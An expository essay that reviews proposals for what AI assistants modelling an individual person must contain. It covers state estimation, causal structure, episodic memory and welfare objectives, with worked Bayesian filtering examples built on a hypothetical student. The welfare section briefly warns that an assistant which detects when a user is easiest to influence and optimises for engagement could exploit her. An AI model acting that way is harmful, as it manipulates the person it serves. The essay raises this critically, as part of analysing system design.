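# Minimum requirements for AI systems that model individual people

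## What it means to model one particular person

Study assistants, health coaches and companion chatbots deal with the same people repeatedly, and many keep some representation of each person. Such a representation is a model of a person because it stands for one individual and somebody uses it to describe her, predict what she will do or choose how to act towards her. Researchers disagree about how much a system must contain before its makers can fairly claim that it models anyone. *You Are in Control of Your State* (Biswas, Gupta and Mukherjee, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a student who gets an examiner's comment on an essay, rewrites for two hours and hands in a stronger draft. A week later she gets the identical comment on another essay. This time she closes the document, sleeps badly and stays away from it for three days.

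Just before each comment arrives, an assistant has to forecast what the student will do. It has access to her coursework, her calendar and its past conversations with her. If it uses only who she is and what the comment says, it must give the same forecast in both weeks, because neither has changed. To do better, it needs other information, such as how she slept, what else was due and how she took the first comment. Biswas and colleagues attribute the difference between the weeks to her state, meaning her changing condition when the comment arrives. The example is hypothetical, though most teachers will have met something like it.

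### Five things that go by one name

People use "model of a person" for at least five different things, which differ in the questions they can be used to answer. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes assistants that support one person over long periods, sorts several of them this way.

A profile is a list of facts, traits or preferences that a system stores to describe what a user is like. A trait is a characteristic that stays roughly the same across situations. The student's profile might describe her as a second-year history student who is conscientious and likes blunt feedback. One can check the profile by seeing whether each entry is true. A profile makes no predictions on its own, although another program can use it as an input.

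To use a persona, somebody writes a description, such as "a twenty-year-old history student who takes criticism hard", and tells a language model (a program that generates text) to act it out. The model produces a plausible reaction for somebody who fits that description. Because the description often fits a whole group, the persona can be right about history students in general and wrong about a particular student. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, a study of artificial respondents for market research, point out that a researcher can combine models of individuals into any group she likes but cannot break a group persona down into the individuals.

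A digital twin is a model built from one real person's data to answer or behave as that person would. Kinzinger and Hartmann made twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed the same respondents for decades. They gave language models each person's survey answers, then asked 183 other questions whose real answers they had withheld. A similar twin of the student could probably give her view of blunt feedback. It could distinguish one week from the other only if its data included something about those weeks. Kinzinger and Hartmann call every twin lossy because no set of inputs captures a whole person.

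Researchers use the term "digital twin" loosely. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) applies it both to a language model that receives a person's own posts and to one that receives only the person's scores on the Big Five, the broad personality traits that psychologists most often measure. The second is effectively a persona. In *AI YOU Town* (2026), Lin, Dai and colleagues list personas for demographic groups, for fictional or public characters and for real individuals, and call the last kind a personal digital twin. In health research, a "human digital twin" is often a representation of a person that is kept up to date with data from sensors and records. Ding and colleagues regard a faithful twin of a complete person as a goal that nobody can yet achieve.

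A memory store is a searchable record of past conversations and events, including what has happened to her. In the second week, the assistant could look up the first essay and find the comment, the two hours of rewriting and the better draft. That precedent is useful, but in this case it is also misleading. The right tests for a memory store are whether it returns the correct record with its source, and whether she can correct or delete what it holds.

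Ding and colleagues reserve the term "personal world model" for a more ambitious model, one that predicts how a person's condition and life events will develop under alternative decisions and kinds of support. Its inputs are the person's history, their present circumstances and a scenario describing what they might do, what the assistant might do and what might change around them. Its output is a range of possible futures with a probability for each. For the student, the assistant could compare the likely effects of a comment tonight, a comment tomorrow morning, and a comment tonight with an offer to talk it through. The most important checks are whether events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time, and whether the model correctly predicts how the person responds to support. Ding and colleagues offer the idea as a way of organising research, and its accuracy remains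 to be shown separately for each use.

The five can contain one another. A personal world model may draw on a profile and a memory store, and a language model may generate some of its scenarios. But an assistant becomes a personal world model only if it forecasts how the student's life would go under different choices and somebody checks those forecasts. Looking up facts about her or adapting the tone of an answer to her is not enough.

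### Well enough for what?

Each of these leaves out most of the student, just as any model leaves out most of what it models. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, allowed for this in his 1965 paper *Matter, Mind and Models*. He defined one thing as a model of another, for a given observer, to the extent that the observer can use it to answer questions that interest him about the other. Minsky insisted that the relation includes the person asking as well as the thing and the model. Without the person asking, people who argue over which features are "essential" have no way to settle it.

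So we can only judge whether a system models her well enough once we say what the model is for. The profile is enough for a tutor deciding whether to send comments in writing or discuss them face to face, but not for the assistant on the night of the second essay. Even a perfect forecast is useless if it arrives after the comment does, or in a form the tutor can't interpret. One correct forecast is also weak evidence that a model is adequate, because it may be luck. A model is adequate for a purpose if it would usually serve that purpose for the people who actually use it, in the conditions in which they use it.

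A model's purpose also determines what it should include. *Human-Oriented World Model* (Hou, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that follows someone through a series of badminton sessions. An unsteady movement may be normal for that player, result from a harder exercise, or indicate a change such as fatigue. To tell these apart, the assistant needs records of earlier sessions and some estimate of the player's present condition, but not the player's taste in films. A model of the student should probably include her sleep and deadlines, but not her badminton technique.

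In *Too Human to Model*, Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025) argue that a more lifelike model is not necessarily a better one. Their example is the Bass model, a classic account of how new products spread. In it, the share of people who newly adopt a product in a given period is (p + qF)(1 − F), where F is the share who already have it, p is the influence of advertising and q is the influence of other adopters. The values of p and q are enough to produce the whole adoption curve. In their thought experiment, a modeller replaces the formula with a hundred characters played by a language model. A conversation of a few minutes then has to represent a change of mind that would take a year. If the characters talk naturally, small talk obscures the decision, and if the modeller keeps them to the subject, she partly determines the result herself. The resulting model is too wordy to explain how products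 spread and still too artificial to be realistic.

Their target is explaining whole societies, and an assistant that forecasts one student's evening may not need to explain anything. But a narrower point carries over, which is that a twin's ability to write convincingly in the student's voice is weak evidence that it can forecast whether she will reopen the document.

### Four purposes

*Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) sorts data analysis into three tasks: describing the world, predicting one part of it from another, and predicting how it would be if something were different. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (Sosa and Betancourt, 2026) treats deciding what to do as a further task with its own target and tests. A model of a single person can therefore serve four purposes, and each generally requires more of the model than the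 one before.

The least demanding way to model a person is to describe her. For example, a description of a student could include that she has rewritten seven of her last ten drafts and that she works mostly at night. Anyone with the records can check such statements.

The next task is to predict what she will do in familiar conditions, such as whether she will rewrite this draft if her life goes on as it has. The forecaster looks for the rule with the smallest average error over occasions like the past ones, and does not need to know why the rule works. If she tends to abandon drafts she opens after midnight, a late hour helps predict that she will abandon this one, whether the cause is the hour itself or the bad day that kept her up. The rule may fail when conditions change, for instance when a new examiner takes over.

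Even this purpose covers different goals. Kinzinger and Hartmann scored their twins partly on how close each answer was to the person's own. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 where the person answered 5 gets 0.833 out of 1. They also scored whether the twins put people in the right order on each question. Having the language models reason before answering improved the ordering but not the closeness. A firm that wants to find its keenest customers could reasonably prefer different twins from a firm that wants to predict one customer's answer.

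The third purpose is predicting what she will do when something changes, especially through an intervention, which is a change somebody makes from outside, such as the assistant holding a comment back until morning. To forecast an intervention's effect, the assistant must compare two outcomes, only one of which will ever happen. Ordinary prediction does not provide that comparison, even when it is accurate. Hernán and colleagues give the example of patients with heart failure, among whom an earlier hospital stay may help to predict death, though this does not mean that hospitals should stop admitting people. Similarly, locking the student's laptop at midnight might rescue her drafts or might do nothing, and the midnight rule is consistent with both. Hernán and colleagues allow an exception for systems with known rules. A program that plays the board game Go can predict what would follow from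 any move, because it has the rules and can simulate as many games as needed. The assistant has no such rules for the student, and nobody can repeat her Tuesday to see how a change would have affected it.

Acting on her behalf is the most demanding of the four. Sosa and Betancourt note that even accurate probabilities aren't enough to choose an action until somebody has specified the available actions, their drawbacks and the constraints. They also warn against the common mistake of helping whoever is at highest risk instead of whoever would benefit most. For example, a reminder may help least with the essay the student is most likely to abandon. Ding and colleagues address permission through the example of an older person who misses a dose of medicine. A program can send another reminder and a robot can bring the pills, but neither action shows whether the person forgot, felt side effects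 or chose not to take it. Ding and colleagues therefore separate the forecast from the authority to act on it, and they include asking the person and doing nothing among the options.

Acting on a person's behalf can also mean acting in her place. Lin and colleagues imagine an online town where people's digital twins make friends and take paid work, and one woman's twin is a school counsellor. An error in that model would affect the pupils as well as the woman.

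The four tasks are increasingly demanding, but success at a more demanding one does not guarantee success at the others. Suppose a university delays comments by a night for a random half of a thousand students. It may learn the average effect of the delay quite precisely and still be unable to forecast what a particular student will do with or without the delay. Sosa and Betancourt state the general rule that success at one task does not establish success at another.

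### The four proposed requirements

In a 2026 paper, Suraj Biswas and colleagues made a stricter proposal, listing four properties that any system must have if it claims to model an individual human. They describe these properties as "jointly necessary". A necessary condition must be met for something to occur, while a sufficient condition guarantees that it occurs. Water, for example, is necessary for human life but not sufficient.

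The first property is a persistent state, an estimate of the person's changing condition that the system keeps up to date and carries from one encounter to the next. The second is an explicit causal structure, a representation of what affects what in her life that can be used to work out the result of a change. The third is an episodic memory, which records particular events with their time and circumstances rather than general facts drawn from them. The fourth is an objective aligned with her welfare, so that the system optimizes for how well her life goes for her rather than for her engagement, the clicks, minutes and return visits that a company can count.

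Calling the four properties jointly necessary means that a system lacking any one of them fails to model a person. Having all four may not be enough. The claim also doesn't specify what the model is for, and a property that an assistant needs when it acts for the student may add nothing when it only has to describe her.

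## The argument that four properties are jointly necessary

Suraj Biswas first made the claim in a sole-authored 2026 preprint, *Human Modelling Requires a Causal Architecture of Behaviour and Biology, Not Correlation*. In its companion paper, the one about the student and her two essays, Biswas and colleagues state the four properties in one sentence and cite the preprint for the argument that a system needs them. They also supply most of the ideas that argument would use. The numbered argument below is reconstructed from the companion paper, so its wording and order are not Biswas's.

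The argument depends on how Biswas and colleagues define a state. Suppose an event X, such as the examiner's comment, reaches the student. H is her history up to that moment, A is the decision she makes next and Y is the outcome. Her state S is the hidden quantity that, together with X and H, determines how probable each decision and outcome is, written P(A, Y | X, S, H). Biswas and colleagues think of S as a set of weights for how much factors such as tiredness, stress and confidence affect the way she takes a comment. These weights change during the day.

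### From a variable person to four properties

1. The same person often responds differently to the same event on different occasions, and neither the event nor her stable traits explain the difference.
2. The difference comes from her state, which changes within hours and carries over from one occasion to the next. A model of her therefore needs a state estimate that it keeps up to date (persistent state).
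3. Her state and the event cause what she does. Records of what has happened together do not settle what would happen if somebody changed one of them, so the model also needs a representation of what affects what (explicit causal structure).
4. Her response depends on her own history as well, and a system can work out what would have happened on a past occasion only if it has a record of that occasion (episodic memory).
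5. A system that can tell when she is easiest to influence can serve her or exploit her, and one that pursues engagement will tend to exploit her (an objective aligned with her welfare).
6. So a system that lacks any of the four properties fails to model her.

Psychologists have long known that people vary in this way, but they disagree about why. Biswas and colleagues argue that the variation left after measuring mood, sleep and time of day is the effect of the state rather than noise. But their definition allows for noise, because a state determines only probabilities. Suppose the student has a 60 per cent chance of rewriting after a harsh comment every week, whatever her state. Her responses in any two weeks will then differ 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), so one pair of essays can't show that her state changed. A researcher would need to observe her on many occasions and show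 that estimating her state improved the forecasts.

Biswas and colleagues doubt that asking her how she is would be enough, because they distrust what people say about their own decisions. They cite estimates that the nervous system handles about 100 billion neural events a second while conscious thought handles 40 to 60 bits, and they infer that her explanation of why she closed the document leaves out most of the causes. The two figures are in different units, so the ratio between them means little. They also cite better evidence that people often misidentify the causes of their own behaviour. Asking her could still help, though, because someone who can't explain why she closed a document may still know that she slept four hours.

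The argument that a model needs causes as well as records is stronger. Records can predict behaviour without showing what would change it. The midnight rule, for example, predicts abandoned drafts but does not show whether locking the laptop would save any. In *Predicting human behaviour*, the cognitive scientist Stafford reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. People adapt to experience and differ over time, so data on their past behaviour are of limited use in new circumstances without an account of why they behaved that way.

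Neither argument shows that the causal structure has to be explicit, such as a diagram or a set of equations that somebody could inspect. Biswas and colleagues cite a result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which they summarise as showing that any agent that copes with changed conditions must have acquired an approximate causal model *implicitly*. A large neural network might have such a model without anyone being able to point to it. Biswas and colleagues give a separate reason for making the structure explicit, which concerns fairness rather than accuracy. They say that a person whose state a system infers has a claim to know what a recommendation is acting on, and on what evidence.

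Of the four properties, episodic memory has the weakest support. The definition of a state includes history, but a good enough estimate of a person's state might already contain everything in her history that matters. Biswas and colleagues illustrate state, as a simplification, with a Markov chain, a model in which the next condition depends only on the present one. In such a model, a record of last week's essay adds nothing once the system has her present state right. A better argument for episodic memory is that the system needs to go back to a particular occasion and work out what would have happened if something had been different.

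As for welfare, Biswas and colleagues accept that the same instrument could be used to extract engagement. If so, a system could model a person as accurately with the wrong objective as with the right one, which is why some researchers put welfare outside the model altogether.

### Four meanings of "must"

The argument concludes that a system *must* have the four properties, and the word could mean several things.

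The four properties could be necessary by definition, as three sides are for a triangle. A system that lacked one of them would then not count as a model of a person, however well it performed. No experiment could refute this claim, but anyone who uses the word "model" differently can reject it. Minsky defines a model of a thing as whatever lets its user answer her questions about that thing, which does not support a fixed list of required properties.

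Calling a property necessary could mean that a system needs it for prediction, because forecasts get worse without it. This is a factual claim, and it may be true of some forecasts but not others. A system without the property may also forecast slightly worse but still well enough.

It could mean that a system needs the property to work out the effects of an intervention, such as somebody holding the comment back until morning.

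Calling a property necessary could also mean that a system without it shouldn't be released to the public, even though engineers could build one and it might work.

The premises about variation and state support the claim about prediction. They also bear on the claim about intervention if, as Biswas and colleagues think, a message's effect depends on the person's state when she receives it. The premise about causes mainly supports the claim about intervention, but it also supports the claim about prediction when conditions change. The premise about memory supports the part of the intervention claim that concerns counterfactuals about past occasions, and it supports the claim about prediction only where the state estimate has lost useful information. The premise about welfare supports only the claim about deployment.

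None of the premises establishes the definitional claim, although the phrase "any system claiming to model an individual human" sounds most like a definition. Nor does the argument show that all four properties are necessary under any single meaning of "must". It works best for an assistant that forecasts what the student will do, chooses when to step in, learns from what it did last time and is sold to the public. Such an assistant plausibly needs everything on the list, except that the requirement for its causal structure to be explicit rests on the student's right to an explanation. A researcher's model that only describes how her last ten drafts went does not need all four properties.

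### Six operational requirements

Biswas and colleagues come close to this narrower claim. In the companion paper, they list six things a system has to do and apply the list only to deployed systems meant to support interventions based on a person's state. They don't match the six requirements to the four properties, so the last column of the table is an inference from what each requirement involves.

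| Requirement | What the system has to do | Property it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| State estimation | Maintain an estimate for each person and update it closer to hourly than daily | Persistent state |
| Causal attribution | When an outcome is unexpected, work out whether the reason was biological, physiological, neuropsychological or in the surroundings | Causal structure |
| Timing | Intervene while the person's state is shifting, and not whenever she shows signs of engagement | Persistent state, causal structure |
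| Individual forecasts | Give probabilities for this person's next outcomes under each intervention | Persistent state, causal structure |
| Counterfactual replay | Reconstruct what would have happened on a past occasion under another intervention | Causal structure, episodic memory |
| Separating welfare from engagement | Keep clicks and time spent apart from long-term goals in the system's objective | Welfare-aligned objective |

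Only counterfactual replay clearly requires episodic memory. Learning the right timing takes long records of the person, but a system could reduce those records to a few statistics and discard the episodes. Biswas and colleagues call replay the only operational sign of genuine causal inference about an individual. It is the hardest requirement to check because the alternative never happened. They propose waiting until the person is in a similar state again and comparing the two occasions.

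The welfare requirement is weaker than the property it belongs to. A company could score the student's long-term goals separately from her clicks and still give nearly all the weight to the clicks. Separate scores make it possible to pursue her welfare, but someone still has to decide to do so.

### Predictions and evidence

Biswas and colleagues also derive seven predictions. Each contrasts a "state-aware" system with a "correlational baseline", roughly a system that works from stable user features and population averages. The four below would be the most informative to test.

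One claim is that timing matters more than content. Researchers would test this with a micro-randomised trial, in which they repeatedly randomise both the moment and the wording, independently of each other, for the same person. Because the moments are random, a good result couldn't come from the system choosing easy ones. But the result would depend heavily on which wordings the researchers compared, since timing would look decisive if the reminders were nearly identical. They would also have to decide in advance which moments count as a shift in state, or they could pick out the successful ones afterwards.

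Another prediction is that a state-aware system's forecasts become better calibrated the longer it observes someone, while the baseline's calibration levels off and then gets worse. The test is to plot calibration against length of observation for people left out of the training data. But if only the state-aware system learns from the person's own records, those records could explain its whole advantage. Hou and colleagues suggest separating the explanations by comparing four predictors: one shared by everyone, one that adds the person's usual level, one that also adds their typical patterns of change, and one that revises those patterns as it observes more. If adding the usual level produces the whole gain, the gain did not come from tracking the person's state.

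The most direct test of counterfactual replay uses pairs of episodes. Suppose the student is in much the same state on two occasions, and the assistant passes on the comment at night the first time and in the morning the second. The system should predict the outcome of each episode from the other equally well. Biswas and colleagues expect correlational systems to fail this test. Suitable pairs are hard to find because the system's own state estimate determines which episodes count as similar. The first comment may also have changed how the student takes the second.

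The prediction about welfare is that designers can make a state-aware system pursue long-term welfare with a controlled loss of engagement, whereas a correlational system would lose much more. The test compares how much welfare and engagement each system achieves as designers shift the weight between the two, using welfare goals that users have stated. A positive result would be useful to a company worried about losing users, but it would not show whether a system needs a welfare objective to model anyone.

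The prediction closest to the opening premise is that, for a given kind of event, outcomes vary more within people than between them after controlling for people's stable characteristics. This prediction is less informative than it seems, because stable characteristics can only explain differences between people. Controlling for them reduces the variation between people but not the variation within them, so the prediction becomes easier to confirm as the researcher measures those characteristics better.

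Even if all seven predictions came true, they would not show that each of the four properties is necessary, because every prediction compares a system built on the whole framework with one built without it. To show that episodic memory is necessary, for instance, researchers would have to remove only episodic memory and find out what the system could no longer do.

So far the evidence comes from a commercial platform in India that sends people personalised prompts and exercises. Biswas and colleagues observed more than 200,000 consenting users over 24 months, about 70 per cent students, 20 per cent developers, 8 per cent company founders and 2 per cent researchers. The platform logs what users do and collects their reports of mood, decisions and life events. It doesn't measure heart-rate variability, cortisol or sleep, so these data alone could not show that a bad evening had a biological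 cause. Biswas and colleagues report no effect sizes and no tests of preregistered hypotheses, and they leave the quantitative analysis to a later paper. They label as illustrative their charts of how outcomes differ between groups and how timing changes an effect. Biswas and Gupta co-founded the company that runs the platform and hold equity in it, and patent applications cover the methods.

The paper describes three patterns in words. Users' weeks have a stable shape, with Mondays resembling other Mondays. This is consistent with a changing state, but the day of the week would predict it just as well. Well-timed prompts tended to have large effects and badly timed ones little or none. However, the platform chose the timing, so people may have received the well-timed prompts on days that would have gone well anyway.

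Finally, outcomes differed more within occupational groups than between them, which Biswas and colleagues take as a sign that state matters more than group. This shows that occupation predicts outcomes poorly, but the variation within a group includes both lasting differences between students and changes in the same student. Only the changes are evidence that state matters.

Biswas and colleagues describe the paper as a position rather than an empirical finding, which is fair. In a follow-up, *Correlation Is Not Enough*, Biswas, Gupta and Mukherjee (2026) tested one component that helps propose causal links between events in a user's life. However, they say they have not run the long-term user studies needed to validate the whole system as an intervention.

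### Other lists for the same job

The four properties are one proposal among several. *Teleology-Driven Affective Computing* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2025), published more than a year before the companion paper, proposes the framework closest to Biswas's list. Affective computing is the study of systems that recognise and respond to emotions, and "teleology" refers to the idea that emotions serve a person's goals. Yin and colleagues want to collect detailed records of emotional events in people's lives, including the situation, the person's beliefs and goals, what she did and how far the outcome met her needs. They would gather these records by prompting people several times a day, having them reconstruct the day afterwards, and using scenes in virtual reality.

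A program would learn a causal graph from each person's records. In the simplest version, every variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus a remainder: xᵢ = Σⱼ aⱼᵢxⱼ + zᵢ, where aⱼᵢ is the strength of the effect of variable j on variable i, and zᵢ covers whatever the graph leaves out. The program could set one variable to a new value and recalculate the others to simulate how that person would react. An assistant would then practise on many simulated people by trial and error, with rewards weighted towards lasting well-being.

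Yin and colleagues therefore require an explicit causal structure and a welfare objective, as Biswas does. They use gambling to explain why the objective can't just be to satisfy the person's immediate wants, since a gambler gets real excitement at the expense of money, relationships and work. They use the records of events mainly to build the simulations, and the steps they describe don't include recalling a particular episode during a conversation. They also include the well-being of the group, an aim missing from Biswas's list. An assistant that pursued this aim might sometimes put other people's interests ahead of those of the person it models.

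Ding and colleagues set out five properties of an assistant organised around one person. Such an assistant models the person as well as the task, works over long periods, can intervene, shares the work with her and protects her control over her own life. They call these properties "jointly important", which is weaker than "jointly necessary", and say that they mark a centre of gravity rather than a strict boundary. Their design has separate parts for perceiving, remembering, predicting and choosing support. The memory holds seven kinds of record, including episodic memory, how she responded to earlier support and what she has asked the system to forget.

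The personal world model makes the predictions, and it contains much less than Biswas requires. It needs a state estimate that expresses uncertainty. It draws on the memory but need not contain it, and a separate policy chooses the action. Causal structure is optional, though Ding and colleagues reserve questions about the effect of an intervention for a "stronger" causal version. They warn that writing a model in causal notation does not remove hidden factors that influenced both the support she received and the outcome.

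The warning is sound, but it is hard to reconcile with treating causal structure as optional. An assistant that compares a reminder tonight with one tomorrow to choose between them relies on an estimate of their effects, whether or not its designers call the model causal. For any system that picks interventions, Biswas's stricter list seems right, at least in requiring causal knowledge.

*Beyond Large Language Models* (2026) also includes a changing state, in the form of a "mental world model" of how a person's mental states evolve with her history. The framework of Hou and colleagues includes one too, but it builds directly on the work of Ding and colleagues, so the agreement between them is weaker support than an independent result would be. Hou and colleagues divide the job into estimating the person's state, storing her experience, predicting how she will change, and passing forecasts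 to an outside policy that weighs them against her goals. Unlike Ding and colleagues, they count memory as part of the individual model, alongside the state estimate and learned patterns such as how quickly a badminton player recovers after a rest. They too ask for further evidence before anyone treats a forecast as a causal claim.

Hou and colleagues differ most from Biswas in how they treat their own list. They want researchers to test the hypotheses that a person's history improves the estimate of her present state and that it improves forecasts beyond knowing her usual level. They accept that current observations may sometimes be enough, and that old records, or records attached to the wrong person, can make an estimate worse. If a badminton assistant did equally well without its record of past sessions, episodic memory would not be necessary for its purpose.

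## Persistent state and how a system keeps track of it

The first property on Biswas's list, a persistent state, is a requirement on the system, since the student has a changing condition whether or not anybody models it. Biswas asks the assistant to keep an estimate of that condition from one encounter to the next. Whether the assistant must do so depends on what a state is, and statisticians and engineers normally use a stricter definition than Biswas does.

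### What counts as a state

In the usual sense, a state makes the rest of the past irrelevant. Let X be the next event, A what the person does next, H her history and S her condition when the event arrives. Then S is a state if

P(A | X, S, H) = P(A | X, S),

which means that anyone who already knows S and X gains nothing by also learning H. The same must hold for predicting her next state, or the forecasts would work only once. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026), a study of software agents that carry out long tasks, notes that several theories define a state by asking which pasts have the same future consequences. Suppose the student slept badly, either because of a party next door or because of a cold. If she would respond identically to everything that might happen next, both pasts put her in the same state.

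Biswas and colleagues leave H in the formula, so their state determines the probabilities only together with the event and her history. The state can therefore omit anything her history already contains, such as how she took the first comment.

The state is also described as a weighting vector, in which the coefficient on each factor, such as tiredness, itself depends on the state. That makes the idea hard to test. If the coefficients were fixed, two more hours of sleep would always have the same effect on a given person, which a researcher could check. If the coefficients can change with the state in any way, the weighted sum can fit almost any pattern of responses, so almost no pattern could show that the idea is wrong.

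It is also too easy to show that some state exists. Laber and Witkiewitz (2017), in *Sufficient Markov Decision Processes with Alternating Deep Neural Networks*, point out that one can write any step-by-step decision process with observable conditions, decisions and outcomes so that only the present matters, for example by counting the whole past as part of the present. Finding a small state that works is harder, and they attempted it with data from a phone-based programme on smoking and heavy drinking among college students.

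However, a proposed state is incomplete if last week's records still improve the forecast when the assistant already has that state. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) introduces a statistical test of whether the present state makes earlier records irrelevant, and applies it to mobile-health data.

*Personas Are Not People* (2026) writes behaviour as Y = τ + s(X) + ε, where τ is the person's stable level, s(X) is her response to the situation and ε is noise. Variation that a researcher cannot explain may belong to any of the three, so nobody can simply label it "state". The paper also cites a study of Reddit posts in which about 72 to 74 per cent of the variation was within persons, though that figure includes measurement noise. A persistent state differs from noise in that it carries over from one day to the next. A student who is strained on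 Monday is more likely to be strained on Tuesday, whereas Monday's noise has no effect on Tuesday. The system must also commit to its estimate of her state before it sees the outcome. If an assistant decides that she must have been strained because she closed the document, it can use the same reasoning to explain anything she does, but it cannot predict what she will do.

### Predict, observe, revise

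Hou and colleagues use separate symbols for the person's state and the system's estimate of it, and the difference matters in practice. To oversimplify, suppose the student's state on any given day is either rested or strained. The assistant's estimate is the probability that she is rested, which was 0.7 yesterday. The assistant has also learned from experience with her that the probability of a rested day is 0.8 after a rested day and 0.4 after a strained one. It then updates its estimate in three steps.

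1. Predict. Before hearing from her, the assistant works out how likely she is to be rested today: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68.
2. Observe. She sends a curt reply. She does this with probability 0.2 when rested and 0.6 when strained.
3. Revise. The assistant multiplies each possibility by the probability of a curt reply under it, which gives 0.68 × 0.2 = 0.136 for rested and 0.32 × 0.6 = 0.192 for strained. Rested now has a share of 0.136 / (0.136 + 0.192), or about 0.41.

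Engineers call this procedure Bayesian filtering. It works in the same way with more states and other kinds of observation.

The assistant can now forecast what she will do with the examiner's comment. If she rewrites with probability 0.8 when rested and 0.3 when strained, the chance of a rewrite today is 0.41 × 0.8 + 0.59 × 0.3, or about 0.51. Over the long run she is rested on two days in three, so a system that used only her average rewrite rate would forecast about 0.63.

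The difference is real but modest. Both forecasts are above a half, so an assistant that only had to answer yes or no would say yes either way. If she sent another curt reply the next day, the estimate would fall to about 0.30 and the forecast to 0.45, so the assistant would say no.

The estimate also becomes outdated without new messages. If she sends nothing after the first curt reply, the assistant can only repeat the prediction step, and the probability that she is rested rises from 0.41 to 0.57, 0.63 and 0.65 over the next three days, close to her long-run average of 0.67. Hou and colleagues note more generally that unknown events during a gap add uncertainty about the person's present condition.

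How often an assistant needs new information about a person depends on how quickly that person's state changes. Biswas and colleagues describe slow changes that come from sleep, hormones and the seasons; changes over minutes or hours that come from food, work and other people; and changes within seconds, such as when someone remembers an old commitment. They ask for roughly hourly updates, which would catch the first two kinds of change but usually miss the third.

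It can be hard to confirm that a state exists. Suppose a researcher recorded only whether the student rewrote a draft each day. With the same numbers as before, the state would produce a correlation of about 0.10 between one day and the next, and the researcher would need more than 400 days of records to distinguish it clearly from chance. With messages, sleep records and direct questions, the researcher could confirm the state much sooner.

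### Storing the estimate or rereading the history

*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) defines the estimate as b = p(s | h), the probability of each state given the history so far, so the history and the update rules completely determine the estimate. An assistant that keeps every message but never saves an estimate could recompute 0.41 by starting from the student's first reply and repeating the three steps for each day.

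This undermines the strict reading of Biswas's requirement. A system needs information from the past to reach the present, and a transcript can carry that information without a stored variable called "state". In principle, a context window, the text a language model can process at once, would be enough if it held the whole history and the model used it properly, although Biswas and colleagues argue in their follow-up paper that modelling a person takes a different kind of memory.

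A full record can even be better than a compressed state. *Kairos* (2026), a paper on models for robots, measures the loss from compressing a system's history into a state as the difference between the best result the system can get from the full history and the best it can get from the state. The loss can be zero but never negative, because a system with the full history can compute the state from it. A full record also lets the assistant correct itself. If the student mentions in May that she had flu in March, the assistant can reread the March record with that in mind, which it couldn't do if it had saved only a daily probability.

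Experiments with neural networks offer some evidence that a system can track state either by storing an estimate or by rereading the history. The transformer, the design behind most language models, computes its predictions from the text it is given. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a transformer on sequences from an artificial process with three hidden states. They could read the correct probabilities of the hidden states from the network's internal activity, although they had trained it only to predict the next symbol. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports the same pattern in recurrent networks, which carry a stored state from step to step. But these were small networks trained on artificial data, and a student's messages are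 far messier.

Large models given the whole history do not always recover the state from it. *Dude, Where's My State?* reviews tests in which models failed even though the information they needed was in their context, and in which accuracy depended on where it appeared. *MNIST-PRO* (2026) tested models on handwritten digits. Almost all the models recognised between 83 and 99 per cent of the digits when shown each one whole. The models did much worse when they had to piece a digit together from partial glimpses, even when they could look back at every earlier glimpse. Replacing the earlier glimpses with a written memory helped some models and hurt others.

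Storing an estimate also reduces computation. If the student sends one reply a day for a year, an assistant with a saved estimate processes 365 replies. One that rereads everything each day processes about 67,000, counting repeats. Once her history outgrows the context window, the second assistant has to drop, summarise or search parts of it anyway. Engineers can reduce the computation by saving the results of earlier reading, but those results are themselves a stored state.

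An explicit state is also easier to inspect. *A modular state-space model of human perception, cognition, and decision dynamics* (Schoonebeek, Cenedese and Jamshidnejad, 2026) uses separate equations for attention, mental state, intention and action, which make it possible to prove, for instance, that the modelled mental state stays within bounds under certain conditions. In tests on simulated patients, a controller that used the model to adjust the difficulty of rehabilitation exercises did better than two simple alternatives. These tests don't show that the model describes real people.

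### When a system has to carry something over

In *Recursive memory for prediction and generation*, Feng and Meng (2026) show when a system that can't see a person's state directly must carry something over from the past. Their result covers any process that, like the simplified student, switches between two hidden states. They assume that the system has the correct probabilities, that these never change, that none of them is zero and that there are finitely many kinds of observation. The system then needs no memory only if today's state has no influence on tomorrow's, or if each observation is as likely in one state as in the other. Otherwise, it can forecast as accurately as one likes only by carrying something over. Neither exception applies to the student, because 0.8 differs from 0.4 and 0.2 differs from 0.6.

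Feng and Meng count any stored record as memory, so their theorem gives no reason to prefer a saved estimate to a transcript. It also requires very little memory. In an example close to the student's, five bits, which can distinguish 32 possibilities, were enough to give the probability of every future event to within about 10 per cent of its correct value, however far ahead the event lay. Such coarse rounding is acceptable because the effect of the filter's rounding errors gradually fades.

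Simulation can take more bits, because small errors accumulate when a system generates the student's next hundred days one at a time and treats each generated day as if it had happened. In the same example, Feng and Meng's method needed nine bits to keep the errors within the same limit over a hundred steps.

A summary can describe the present accurately and still lack the information needed to update it. Suppose an assistant stores only that a student rewrote seven of her last ten drafts. When she finishes another draft, the oldest of the ten drops out of the count, and the assistant can't update the total without knowing whether she rewrote that oldest draft. This is one reason a system may need to keep past events as well as a current estimate.

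Older theorems showed that a system can make the best possible decisions from an estimate like the assistant's, but not that it needs one. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) examines whether performing well requires such an estimate. He considers pairs of histories that end with the same observation but call for opposite bets about what happens next. A system whose memory does not distinguish the two histories has to bet the same way after both, so it must do badly after at least one.

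The student provides such a pair in two mornings when she replies curtly. She was also curt the day before one of them, and friendly the day before the other. If the assistant starts from the same estimate as before, the chance of a rewrite is 0.45 after two curt replies and 0.53 after a friendly reply followed by a curt one. An assistant that looks only at today's message can't tell these mornings apart. By Nayebi's formula, it loses on average at least 6 per cent of the success rate it could have had on them.

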